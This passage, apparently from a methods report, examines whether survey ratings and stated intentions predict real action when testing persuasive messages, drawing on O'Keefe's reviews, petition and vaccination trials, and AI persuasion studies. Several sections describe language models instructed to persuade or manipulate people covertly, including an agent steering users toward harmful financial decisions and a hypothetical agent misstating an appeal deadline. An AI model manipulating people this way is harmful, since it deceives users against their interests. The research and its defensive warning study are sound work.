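The debrief after an experiment with deception has to undo the experiment's effects. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written information and a compulsory quiz. A quiz can confirm that participants understood that the charities and funds were invented, but not that their opinions returned to what they were before. A lasting change of opinion matters little for an imaginary supplement, but it matters more for the policies in the experiments, which were real and included facial recognition by the police and work requirements for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Researchers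 could ask participants for their views again after the debrief to see whether any effect remains.

Debriefing also limits how long researchers can follow people. Once participants know that a claim was false, their later behaviour no longer shows what the deception would have done, but delaying the debriefing by a month would leave them with a false belief in the meantime. This is one reason why evidence on deceptive messages comes mostly from single sessions. In the advice trial, researchers had nothing false to correct, so they could follow up after two or three weeks.

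### What small stakes leave out

Small stakes make a study safer but less informative about costly actions. Caffier and colleagues gave each participant a bonus of 10 US cents to keep or share among six real cancer charities, and promised to pass the donations on. Sharing the bonus is an observed action that costs participants real money, but very little. In the two experiments, 90 and 77 per cent of people gave away at least part of the bonus, a higher share than most fundraisers could expect from people spending their own money.

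Appeals written by the language model received more than those written by humans, at 14.2 compared with 12.7 per cent of the bonus per appeal in the first experiment and 13.3 compared with 10.5 per cent in the second. These differences amount to a fraction of a cent. Everyone saw all six appeals and divided a single bonus, so money given to one charity was unavailable to the others. The experiments therefore show which appeals attracted a larger share, but not whether the model's appeals would increase total giving. Testing that would require showing some people only human-written appeals and others only the model's.

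Even if the bonus is larger, participants have only just received it and may not think of it as their own money. The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on public policy and health, participants in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to commit themselves and to give up money, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. The difference could reflect local attitudes to petitions, charities and supplements, or how much the bonus was worth to participants in each country.

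Money also can't reproduce every burden of a real appeal. Researchers can imitate the paperwork by making participants complete a form of realistic length, but they can't ethically make people fear for their income.

Researchers can at least check whether the message's effect depends on the stakes. In the study with the refused £5 payment, they could randomly assign some people an appeal form that requires one paragraph and others a form that requires half an hour of gathering evidence. If a challenging message raised appeals by 12 percentage points with the short form and 2 with the long one, they would have little reason to expect a large effect on real benefit appeals. If the effect stayed near 12 points, they could be more confident of a large effect, although nobody in the study would have risked more than £5 and half an hour.

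## When a rating or an intention can stand in for action

Counting appeals takes many more participants than asking people whether they would appeal, so researchers often look for a surrogate outcome, an easily measured outcome to use in place of the one that matters. Ratings, attitudes and stated intentions can serve as surrogates for action, but whether they work depends on what the researchers want to know.

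Suppose a developer has written two versions of the message urging the woman to appeal against her refused disability claim, and can afford only a survey to choose between them. The developer needs to know whether the version with the higher average rating leads to more appeals. Researchers test this with a message-level correlation, which compares the averages for whole messages. An individual-level correlation compares participants with one another, so it can show whether people who rate a message highly appeal more often than people who rate it poorly, but it can't help the developer choose a version.

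### How the two correlations can disagree

A message that people rate higher doesn't necessarily produce more action, even if the people who rate a message higher also act on it more. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe shows this with ten invented pairs of scores. His example uses two abstract variables, which the table presents as a person's rating of a message and a score for how far that person acts on it, both out of 100. Five people see message A and five others see message B.

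| | Message A: rating | Message A: action | Message B: rating | Message B: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenest person | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Second | 80 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Third | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Fourth | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Least keen person | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

Across all ten people, the correlation between rating and action is .94, which is very high. Yet message A has the better average rating and message B produces more action, so a developer who went by the ratings would choose the worse message. The message-level correlation is −1. (With only two messages, a correlation between rankings can only be 1 or −1, so this figure gives the direction of the disagreement and not its strength.)

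The disagreement is possible because ratings differ much more between people than between messages. Within each group, ratings range over 40 points, while the two average ratings are only 5 points apart. The correlation of .94 therefore mostly reflects differences between keen and reluctant people. It would also still be .94 if every participant had rated the messages 20 points lower, because a correlation doesn't depend on averages.

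In another of O'Keefe's examples, with three messages and twelve people, the individual-level correlation is .96, but ranking the messages by their ratings gives exactly the wrong order. These examples show that such a mismatch is possible, but they don't show how common it is.

### Why keen people give high ratings

In real studies, the individual-level correlation is usually positive. O'Keefe suggests that this may reflect how ready people already are to change. A smoker who has set a date for quitting finds an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. Six months later the first smoker has quit and the second hasn't, even if the advert influenced neither of them.

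The same could happen with appeals. Suppose 40 of 100 claimants are determined to fight the refusal. They rate the message 6 out of 7, and 20 of them appeal. The other 60 rate it 3, and three of them appeal. People who gave high ratings are ten times as likely to appeal, but all 23 might have appealed without the message.

Several studies that O'Keefe cites fit this explanation, because they link ratings to what people had done before they saw any message, which the messages can't have caused. People who had already had the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, rated messages promoting it more highly than people who hadn't. People who had taken an HIV test in the past year also gave higher ratings to messages recommending one.

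*Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* reports a trial in which researchers in Vermont randomly assigned 569 young adults to see eight messages about the harms of vaping or eight about sun safety. The vaping messages were well received, but a month later the researchers found no effect on beliefs, perceived harms or behaviour. Among those who saw them, people who rated the messages as more effective were less likely to intend to try cigarettes. This analysis was exploratory, but a researcher who had only that group's answers might well have concluded that the messages worked.

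O'Keefe proposes using ratings to learn about the audience instead. The developer might use low ratings to identify claimants who are unlikely to appeal without more help, even if she can't use the ratings to choose which message to send them.

### How often ratings pick the better message

O'Keefe's 2018 review collected 151 comparisons between pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message with the higher rating was also the more persuasive one in 58 per cent of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average message-level correlation was −.053, close to zero. The measures of actual persuasiveness included attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, so the review did not test ratings against behaviour alone.

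Several researchers replied. Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke cited the real-world success of public health campaigns. Seth Noar, Joshua Barker and Marco Yzer pointed out how differently researchers measure ratings and design their studies, and called for more research.

Supporters of ratings also cite positive correlations. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) reports an average correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases. A later review by Noar and colleagues of six studies that followed smokers over time found that ratings correlated at .26 with intentions to quit and at .20 with quitting behaviour.

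O'Keefe answers that these are individual-level correlations, so they have no bearing on the choice between messages. His own 2018 review made the same mistake, stating that a strong correlation across participants would show that ratings identify the better message. He later called that reasoning simply wrong. Some of the studies that researchers cite in defence of ratings couldn't have tested whether ratings identify the better message. In one, every participant saw the same HIV-testing campaign, so there was no other message to compare it with.

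This answer seems right, but the 58 per cent is weaker evidence against ratings than it looks. If the 151 pairs are independent, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 50 and 66 per cent. Errors in measuring actual persuasiveness also make ratings look worse than they are. For example, if 11 per cent of people would appeal after one message and 9 per cent after another, and 200 people see each, chance variation means that the better message would get more appeals in only about three in four such studies. Even a rating that always picked the better message would then seem wrong about a quarter of the time.

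A success rate of 58 per cent would still be of little use to the developer. Suppose one version of a message leads to 14 appeals for every 100 people who receive it, and the other leads to 10. She would get an average of 12 appeals by tossing a coin, 12.3 by choosing on ratings, and 14 by choosing correctly every time.

O'Keefe's evidence comes from persuasive messages in general, not from conversations with AI. The few comparisons from AI experiments give no stronger support for using ratings to judge a message's effects. In the purchase scenarios tested by Sabour and colleagues, the best-liked agent shifted the fewest decisions to a harmful option. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the best-liked version left people less willing to make amends. However, each experiment compared only two or three versions, too few for a meaningful correlation between ratings and effects.

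### Whether better questions make better surrogates

Participants can rate the message ("This message is convincing") or its effect on them ("This message makes me want to appeal"). One reason to expect the second wording to predict behaviour better is the principle of compatibility from research on attitudes, which holds that a measure predicts a behaviour best when it is as specific as the behaviour.

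Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, compared the two wordings using data from a randomised trial with smokers in the San Francisco Bay Area. For three weeks, the researchers labelled participants' cigarette packs with warnings about chemicals in smoke, such as formaldehyde, or requests not to drop litter. At the final visit, 703 smokers scored six statements about the message, such as "This message is powerful", and three about its effect on them, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke". They also reported what they had done about their smoking.

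The two sets of answers were closely related (a correlation of .82). When the researchers allowed for this overlap, the statements about the message were linked mainly to how much attention smokers had paid to the labels, while the statements about its effect were linked to behaviour. Smokers who scored the statements about effect higher had more often put out a cigarette early (a coefficient of 0.36, where 0 means no link), had more often gone without one (0.53) and were more likely to have stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit (0.66).

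Smokers who rated the message itself more highly were, if anything, less likely to have tried to quit (−0.35). Baig and colleagues advise caution about this result because separating two measures that overlap so much can produce spurious links.

The study suggests that "This message makes me want to appeal" is a better survey item than "This message is convincing", but only for predicting who will act, because the results are again at the individual level. Smokers gave all their answers at the same visit, so one who had just tried to quit may have been readier to say that the label put her off smoking. The behaviour was also self-reported.

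Another finding from Baig and colleagues supports O'Keefe's explanation about readiness. The pattern was similar when they analysed people who had received the chemical labels and people who had received the litter labels separately, though some links were no longer significant in these smaller groups. A request not to drop litter gives a smoker little reason to quit. If people who say it discourages them from smoking also smoke less, their answers probably reflect how they already felt about smoking.

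Baig and colleagues argue that researchers can discard messages with poor scores for perceived effect, because those messages won't change behaviour. They didn't test whether poorly scored messages failed, so their data don't establish this. The rule would also be risky for challenging messages, since the woman who finds her agent pushy might deny that its reply makes her want to appeal and still file an appeal later.

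### Whether attitudes and intentions do better than ratings

Researchers can calculate a treatment effect on attitudes and intentions even when the comparison group saw no message, which they can't do with ratings. If people have stronger intentions after message A than after message B, the difference comes from the messages, not from how keen the participants already were.

O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined whether differences in how messages affect attitudes and intentions carry over to behaviour. He drew on 317 studies of 22 message variations, such as telling a story or just giving the arguments, and stressing what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. Within each study, he compared one version's advantage over the other across outcomes. He concluded that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar"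 for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

This is the best evidence in favour of survey outcomes. It implies that a developer who can't count appeals could compare her two versions on intentions instead and expect the better one to show about the same advantage.

This is compatible with the meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran, in which behaviour changed only a little more than half as much as intention, because they asked a different question. They mostly compared a treatment with no treatment or a weaker one, and included only experiments in which intentions had clearly changed. That selection favours experiments in which chance made the effect on intentions look larger than it was. O'Keefe compared one version of a message with another. Answers to an intention question can overstate how many people each version will move to act and still show correctly which version is better. The developer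 could therefore use the question to choose a version but not to forecast the number of appeals.

The outcomes might also look alike for a less encouraging reason. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message variations and found that the average differences between versions were small. If one version is barely better than the other on both attitudes and behaviour, the two results will be similar. That wouldn't show that measuring attitudes can identify the rare message that is much better than its alternatives.

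Surveys also have less of an advantage when the difference between messages is small. To detect a difference of d = 0.1 between two versions with the usual 80 per cent power, researchers need about 1,570 people per group, whether they measure intentions or anything else on a continuous scale. The 95 people per group in the earlier example were enough only because the message raised intentions by 20 percentage points.

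### Petitions that people really signed

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with AI conversations in two petition experiments, which produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight political issues, each with a real petition backed by a real organisation. One petition opposed facial recognition, and another called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs.

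Participants first rated their support for the petition and the organisation on a 7-point scale, then exchanged two to ten messages with a language model. About a fifth of them, the comparison group, discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. The model had instructions to persuade the rest to sign without revealing that it was trying to, which made those conversations deceptive.

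Afterwards, participants rated their support again and could sign the petition by entering their name and email address in a window that passed them on to the petition's website. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points over the neutral ones in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment also offered other ways to help. In one task, participants could earn the organisation 3 pence per click, up to £3 for 100 clicks. This is a simple way to measure effort, because a person who only wants to look supportive will probably stop early.

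In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each:

| Strategy | What the model tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotion | Stir empathy and outrage with vivid images |
| Planning | Help the person settle when, where and how to act |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Escalating commitment | Move from shared values to an intention and then to a pledge |
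| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Information about the issue | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause |
| Information about impact | Show how individual actions lead to measurable results |
| Free choice | Use any of these strategies, or none |

The researchers calculated each strategy's effect on attitudes and on signing. If attitudes were a good surrogate for signing, the strategies that changed attitudes most would also have produced the most signatures. The correlation across the eight strategies was only 0.18. In the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt, the correlation across the 15 conditions was 0.05.

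The results for attitudes and signing differed most clearly for information about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Much of the earlier research on AI persuasion measured attitudes. One example is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and found that information drove the changes in attitude. A campaigner who relied on that finding to collect signatures would have chosen the weakest of the eight strategies.

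### How much the missing correlation shows

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour. Their experiments had thousands of participants, but a message-level correlation depends on the number of conditions, which was very small (15 and 8).

An approximate 95 per cent interval shows which true correlations are compatible with the data. It runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the two gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. (This treats the 15 conditions as independent, although several of them shared a model or a prompt.)

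A correlation of 0.5 would be useful because, if scores follow a bell-shaped curve, the message with the larger effect on attitudes would also have the larger effect on action in about two out of three pairs of messages. By the same calculation, the 58 per cent in O'Keefe's 2018 review corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. If the true correlation were 0.5, the first experiment would have had roughly an even chance of finding a significant result, and the second about a one-in-four chance. So a failure to find a correlation is weak evidence that there was none.

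Signing effects also varied little between the eight strategies, which makes any correlation harder to detect. If 1,000 people see each strategy, the share who sign has a chance error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the true effects also differed by about 1.5 points, half of the observed variation would be noise. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.42, even if the researchers had measured attitudes perfectly.

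The two experiments count against a very close match, since a correlation of 0.9 lies well outside both intervals. The second experiment deserves somewhat more weight than its size suggests, because the researchers preregistered this analysis, whereas in the first it was exploratory.

If all eight strategies produce nearly the same number of signatures, a campaigner loses few signatures by choosing a weaker one. A rating or intention that predicts action poorly does the most damage when messages differ greatly in their effect on action.

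### Why the petition results may differ from O'Keefe's review

The two findings may not conflict. O'Keefe compared the size of the differences between messages and found it similar for each outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues looked at whether conditions came in the same order across outcomes. If the messages in each of ten pairs barely differed in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, the average differences would match closely, but the order of the pairs would be mostly noise and the correlation would be close to zero.

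If there is a real conflict, one explanation is that the conversations changed different people in different ways. Attitudes moved mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Someone who already rates her support at 7 out of 7 can still decide to sign, but her rating can't rise. A large change in attitude, such as a move from 2 to 4, still leaves a participant with no reason to sign.

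This would weaken the correlation if some strategies mostly affect opponents and others mostly affect supporters. In an invented example, half the participants support a petition and half don't:

| | Facts about the issue | A plan for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in support among non-supporters | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise in support among supporters | 0 | 0 |
| Average rise in support | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
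| Non-supporters who sign | 10% | 10% |
| Supporters who sign | 50% | 70% |
| Everyone who signs | 30% | 40% |

The facts change attitudes more than the plan does, but the plan gets more signatures. A developer of an appeals agent could face the same problem. Facts about the overlooked doctor's report might persuade claimants who thought the refusal was fair, but those who already think it unfair might need only the address and the deadline. She could check this by reporting results separately for claimants who did and didn't want to appeal at the start.

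The kinds of message also differed. Using a story instead of an argument doesn't change a message's purpose, and either may work by making the person more favourable to the action. Several strategies in the petition experiment aimed to turn a favourable attitude into action. Planning is the clearest example, since it can help someone sign without changing her opinion of the cause. This can happen, as in Webb and Sheeran's 15 experiments where behaviour changed but intention hardly did.

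The correlation in the petition experiments concerns support for a petition and its sponsor, not the intention to sign. By the principle of compatibility, a question about signing this petition today should predict signatures better than a question about the cause. The results are therefore a reason for caution about attitudes, but they don't show whether intentions would have ranked the eight strategies correctly. Beliefs may also be a poor guide to behaviour, since the finance conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues changed beliefs most but had no clear effect on requests for an adviser.

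A more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), did find similar results for attitudes and actions. AI changed attitudes more than ordinary people and elite debaters did. The paper also compared the language model Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants who talked with the model gave away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who talked with a canvasser.

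This ranking is of persuaders, though, not messages. For the donations, the researchers told the model to explain what a gift would achieve, so they didn't measure attitudes and giving after the same conversations. A large gap between two persuaders may also show up on almost any outcome, while small gaps between versions of a message may not.

### Testing a surrogate before relying on it

Researchers can check whether a rating or an intention can stand in for action in their own setting by measuring it and the action for the same messages. Asking people about their intentions can change their behaviour, so researchers can ask one sample about intentions, measure action in another, and compare the averages for each message. This design can't show whether a given person's intention matches their action, but researchers don't need to know that to choose between messages.

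To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a message-level correlation of 0.5, such a test needs about 29 messages. With 1,000 people per message to measure the action alone, that makes 29,000 participants. A platform with many users might manage this, but most research teams couldn't. A smaller team could test four or five messages that differ as much as possible and see whether the survey at least identifies the best and the worst. If it doesn't, the team has good reason not to use it for choosing between more similar messages.

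A surrogate that passes may stop predicting behaviour when the messages change. Suppose intentions correctly rank 29 honest messages about appeals. The developer then tests a new message, in which the agent falsely tells claimants that they have three months to appeal when they have only one. People feel less hurried, and more of them say they will appeal. The new message ranks highest on intentions, but most of the people who believe it file too late.

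## How to judge a finding that rests on a survey alone

Readers of a published study usually can't test whether its survey questions predict action. The study may report only that a message raised the share of people who say they would appeal from 40 to 60 per cent. A short calculation shows that the share who actually appeal may not have changed.

### How a survey effect can vanish

Some people who say they would appeal go on to do so, and so may some who say they wouldn't. In any group:

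share who appeal = (share who say yes × share of them who appeal) + (share who say no × share of them who appeal)

Suppose that 40 per cent of claimants who read a plain summary of their refusal letter say they would appeal. A fifth of them do (a conversion rate of 20 per cent), and nobody who says no appeals:

(0.40 × 0.20) + (0.60 × 0) = 8 per cent

A challenging message raises the share who say yes to 60 per cent. But the extra 20 per cent never get round to the form, while everyone else behaves as before. The same 8 per cent of claimants appeal, so the conversion rate is now 8 out of 60, or about 13 per cent:

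(0.60 × 0.133) + (0.40 × 0) = 8 per cent

The message raised the survey result by 20 percentage points but had no effect on appeals. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people behind the increase may have meant their answers when they gave them.

### When the effect shrinks, reverses or grows

The same survey result could occur with other outcomes. Suppose 40 per cent of claimants would say yes whichever text they read, 20 per cent would say yes only after the challenging message, and 40 per cent would say no to both and never appeal. The invented figures below show how many would appeal after different versions of the message.

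| Version of the message | Appeals among the 40% who would say yes anyway | Appeals among the 20% it wins over | Appeals among all claimants | Effect on appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wins agreement but changes no one's behaviour | 20% | 0% | 8% | None |
| The people it wins over act as often as the others | 20% | 20% | 12% | +4 points |
| It leaves some people thinking that the agent has already appealed for them | 10% | 10% | 6% | −2 points |
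| It comes with a form already filled in | 60% | 40% | 32% | +24 points |

In the second version, the effect shrinks from 20 points to 4 because four in five people who say yes don't act. In the third, the agent drafts an appeal during the conversation and some people wrongly assume the agent has sent it, so the message reduces appeals. The filled-in form has a larger effect on appeals than on survey answers because it helps people who would have said yes anyway, and the survey can't detect that help.

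A fixed discount, such as halving every survey effect, can't reliably correct for the gap. All four versions have the same survey effect, so the discount would give the same answer for each, and that answer would be wrong for at least three. It also can't turn a gain into a loss. Even in the second version, the right discount depends on how one expresses the effect. Yes answers and appeals both rise by half, so the effect doesn't shrink as a ratio, but it shrinks by four fifths in percentage points.

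A useful check is to work out what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. Suppose the message would be worth sending if it raised appeals by 3 percentage points. If it changes nothing for the people who would have said yes anyway, then 15 per cent of those it wins over would have to appeal (3 points divided by the 20-point rise in people saying yes). Claimants who needed no persuading appeal only 20 per cent of the time, and those who did need it probably appeal less often. An effect of 3 points is therefore possible, but a reader should want evidence for it.

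### Why conversion rates don't show what a message did

The message changed nobody's behaviour, but the conversion rate still fell from 20 to 13 per cent because the message added less determined people to the group who said yes. A researcher might wrongly conclude that it made people worse at following through.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose a blunt message lists all the paperwork that an appeal requires. Only 20 per cent of claimants now say they would appeal, but the same 8 per cent do. The message has only stopped some people who would never have appealed from saying they would, but because the conversion rate doubles to 40 per cent, it seems to have strengthened people's resolve.

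Random assignment doesn't balance the people who say yes after reading a message, or those who give high or low ratings, because the message affects how people answer. Researchers should therefore compare appeals among everyone assigned to each message, or among people who gave the same answer before reading it.

### Vaccination messages that raised intentions but not vaccinations

In autumn 2022, researchers working with UCLA Health, a health system in California, tested text messages encouraging patients to get a new Covid-19 booster. They randomly assigned patients to one of 14 messages or to none, then checked vaccination records for the next four weeks. The analysis covered 314,824 people.

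The researchers also tested some of the messages in an online survey of 1,774 US adults. Several explained how the new booster differed from earlier doses, who could get it or how serious Covid-19 could be. Others complimented people on completing their first course of vaccination. Compared with a simple message saying the booster was available, these messages raised stated intentions by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, and people found them more persuasive.

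Among the patients, the explanatory messages did no detectably better than the simple message. The estimated differences in vaccination ranged from 0.1 percentage points lower to 0.3 points higher. By a rough calculation, the trial could still have missed a gain of up to about 0.9 points, which might be worth having from a text that costs almost nothing. The survey and the trial also reached different people, so the gap between intention and behaviour may not explain all of the difference between their results.

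Predictions by other people were no more reliable. Another set of messages suggested getting a flu vaccine at the same visit. Of 40 people attending behavioural science conferences, 85 per cent expected one of the two flu messages to work better than a simple reminder, as did 93 per cent of 498 members of the public. Random guessing among the three messages would have produced 67 per cent. The flu messages did not work better than the reminder. In surveys of 989 people eligible for the booster, these messages were rated more persuasive but did not significantly raise intentions, so stated intentions were a better guide to the result than the ratings were.

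Without a text message, 12.4 per cent of patients got the booster, and the messages raised this by 1.1 percentage points on average. Messages telling patients to "claim your dose", a phrase that had worked in an earlier trial with real patients, raised uptake by about 0.8 points more than messages without it, though this comparison was exploratory. One possible explanation is that a reminder helps people who already want the booster but forget to book it, while further arguments may raise the share who say yes without helping anyone remember.

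### When surveys match real decisions

Survey answers sometimes track behaviour closely. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared a survey with real votes on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Some Swiss municipalities held such votes until 2003. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret.

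In the real votes, applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia had a rejection rate 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. To test whether a survey would reveal the same preferences, the researchers recruited 1,979 Swiss citizens from these municipalities in 2014 and showed them invented applicants, described by the same kinds of details as on the leaflets, such as age, origin and language skills.

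The best of five survey designs showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked people to accept or reject each. On average, its estimates of how much each detail mattered came within 2 percentage points of the real votes. A short written description of a single applicant resembled the real leaflet more closely but matched the votes less well, so a more realistic survey isn't necessarily more accurate.

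This was an easier test than predicting appeals, because choosing yes or no on a screen is much like doing so on a ballot paper. Hainmueller and colleagues also analysed only people who said they had voted in such referendums, so the survey answers didn't need to show who would vote. They measured the effects of applicants' characteristics, not of persuasive messages.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found a much poorer match between survey answers and behaviour in hiring. They sent 3,002 invented applications for real apprenticeships in Germany and recorded which ones led to an invitation to an interview or assessment. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 employers completed. This time, they told the employers that the applicants were fictitious.

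| | Real decisions | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation rate | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name instead of a German one | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of having started higher education and dropped out | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

The survey's overall invitation rate was close to the real one, but the survey missed discrimination that occurred and found a penalty for dropping out that did not appear in the real decisions. Discounting all the survey's effects by the same proportion would not correct both errors. The match also did not improve when the researchers looked only at employers who were less inclined to give socially desirable answers, or at those who spent longer on the survey. Showing that a survey predicts how many people act is therefore not enough to show that it predicts what makes them act.

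The effort or risk involved in acting may explain some of the contrast with the Swiss votes. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that, in theory, intentions should predict behaviour less well when people have little control over it or face a high personal risk. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may work better for low-effort decisions, such as forwarding an email, than for inviting someone to an interview. Appealing against a benefits decision takes more effort than casting a vote, so the Swiss result is weak support for a survey about appeals. But effort and risk alone don't explain why employers treated Turkish names differently in practice but not in the survey.

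### Auditing an experiment on warnings about manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested DISARM, a chat interface that warns users that an AI agent may be manipulating them. The study analysed responses from 488 US adults who had asked for advice from an agent built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing it. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

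After the agent's third reply, 238 randomly assigned participants saw a warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open an explanation of how the tactic worked and what its aim might be. The other 250 talked with the same agent without the warning or labels. Everyone rated a belief related to the topic before and after the conversation.

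| Outcome | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the belief the agent promoted (scale of 0 to 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Advice could help with the situation (1 to 7) | 4.74 | 3.70 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The average shift was 12 points smaller with warnings, a reduction of 78 per cent. This figure compares only the averages, and individual shifts varied widely in both groups, so it does not mean that the warnings protected 78 per cent of people.

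| Claim | Does the experiment support it? |
|---|---|
| Warnings reduced the shift in stated beliefs during the session | Yes |
| Warnings lowered people's opinion of the advice | Yes, though the notice may have suggested what to answer |
| Warnings made people less inclined to act on the advice | Yes, as a stated intention |
| Warnings stop people acting on harmful advice | No, this needs observed action |
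| Warnings help people leave a manipulative chatbot | No, because participants had to send at least seven messages |
| Warnings help people tell manipulative advice from honest advice | No, because no one talked with an honest agent |
| The warnings would work in ordinary chatbots | No, because DISARM relied on access to the agent's own plans |

The question about acting on the advice is so broad that someone who planned to follow one harmless suggestion and ignore the rest could truthfully agree. Even without warnings, the average answer was just above the midpoint of 4, so perhaps many participants never intended to do much.

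Warnings about harmful advice can prevent only the harmful actions people would have taken without them. If 6 per cent of unwarned people would have acted on the advice, warnings could prevent at most six such actions per 100 people, however much they changed the average belief. Preventing six could still matter a great deal if each involved someone's savings.

The study also lacked an honest agent, so we can't tell whether the warnings helped people recognise manipulation or made them distrust every reply, which would also have reduced the shift in beliefs. There are signs of wider distrust. By the end of the study, after both groups had learned what the agent was doing, agreement that AI assistants generally have users' best interests in mind had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7 among people who got warnings, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 among the others. If such a warning appeared beside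 a truthful message urging the woman to appeal, she might ignore good advice.

In ordinary use, a system would also have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed with each other only moderately. False alarms could therefore be common.

Researchers could test the claims that the survey leaves untested by randomly assigning people to an honest or a manipulative agent, with or without warnings. Each agent would recommend an invented service, and the honest agent would choose one that suited the participant's needs. Participants could then spend part of a bonus on the service. Useful warnings would reduce purchases after manipulative advice but leave purchases after honest advice roughly unchanged.

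Smith and colleagues also classified 1,927 messages written by people in the warning group. People who went along with the agent more often shifted further towards its aim (a correlation of .28). As with conversion rates, this compares groups that formed during the experiment. People who were harder to persuade may simply have argued more, so the correlation does not show that pushing back protected them. Smith and colleagues make the same point and treat the result as a hypothesis.

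### Simulated participants

Some researchers test messages on simulated participants, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular person would. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but the answers may not match what people would say, let alone what they would do.

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared real and simulated responses to messages about climate change and plastic use. About 1,200 people either read a text or talked with a chatbot, then answered questions about their beliefs, intentions and behaviour. The researchers gave the same materials to simulated participants based on those people's profiles, and to about 1,200 more simulated participants with invented profiles.

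On a scale from 0 to 1, stated intentions rose by about 0.007 among real people, 0.107 among simulated participants with real profiles and 0.187 among those with invented ones. These figures don't match the paper's average scores before and after the messages, which imply rises of 0.015, 0.116 and 0.169. Depending on which figures are used, simulated participants with real profiles overstated the change by roughly 8 to 16 times.

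Another question was about people's existing use of single-use plastic, which had no time to change during one short session. Real people gave almost the same answer before and after, but simulated participants changed theirs by around a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues suspect the models were giving socially desirable answers.

The researchers had also used simulations to choose the messages. They tried seven persuasion strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept the four that seemed to work best, but all four barely changed real people's answers. Newer language models may imitate people better, but researchers would have to show this through the same comparison with real participants. Even a perfect imitation would reproduce only survey answers, since the human answers in this study were self-reports.

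### Questions to ask of a survey-only study

1. Is the conclusion about what people think or what they do? If a benefits office wants to know whether claimants understand its letter or consider its process fair, their answers are the right outcome. The same is true of a study of whether a message creates false beliefs. An agent that convinces the woman that appeals never succeed has misled her even if she never planned to appeal.
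2. Who answered? People with a refused claim know more about their situation than volunteers imagining one, and simulated participants are not in any situation.
3. What did the comparison group see, and could participants guess which answers the researchers wanted?
4. How much harder is the action than the answer? Look for deadlines, forms, costs and the risk of angering someone with power.
5. How many of the people the message won over would have to act for the conclusion to hold? Divide the effect on action that would matter by the effect on stated intention, both in percentage points, and ask whether the result is plausible.
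6. Could the message affect action in a way that the survey would miss? A reminder or a filled-in form may help people whose answers stay the same, while a draft appeal may leave some thinking they have finished.
7. Does any comparison include only people who said yes, liked the message or argued with the agent? If so, the message may have changed who is in the group.
8. Has anyone checked the same kind of answer against observed action? The best check compares effects as well as averages, and uses a similar message and an action of similar difficulty. For choosing between two versions of a message, O'Keefe's 2021 review gives some support to intentions, while the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about attitudes.
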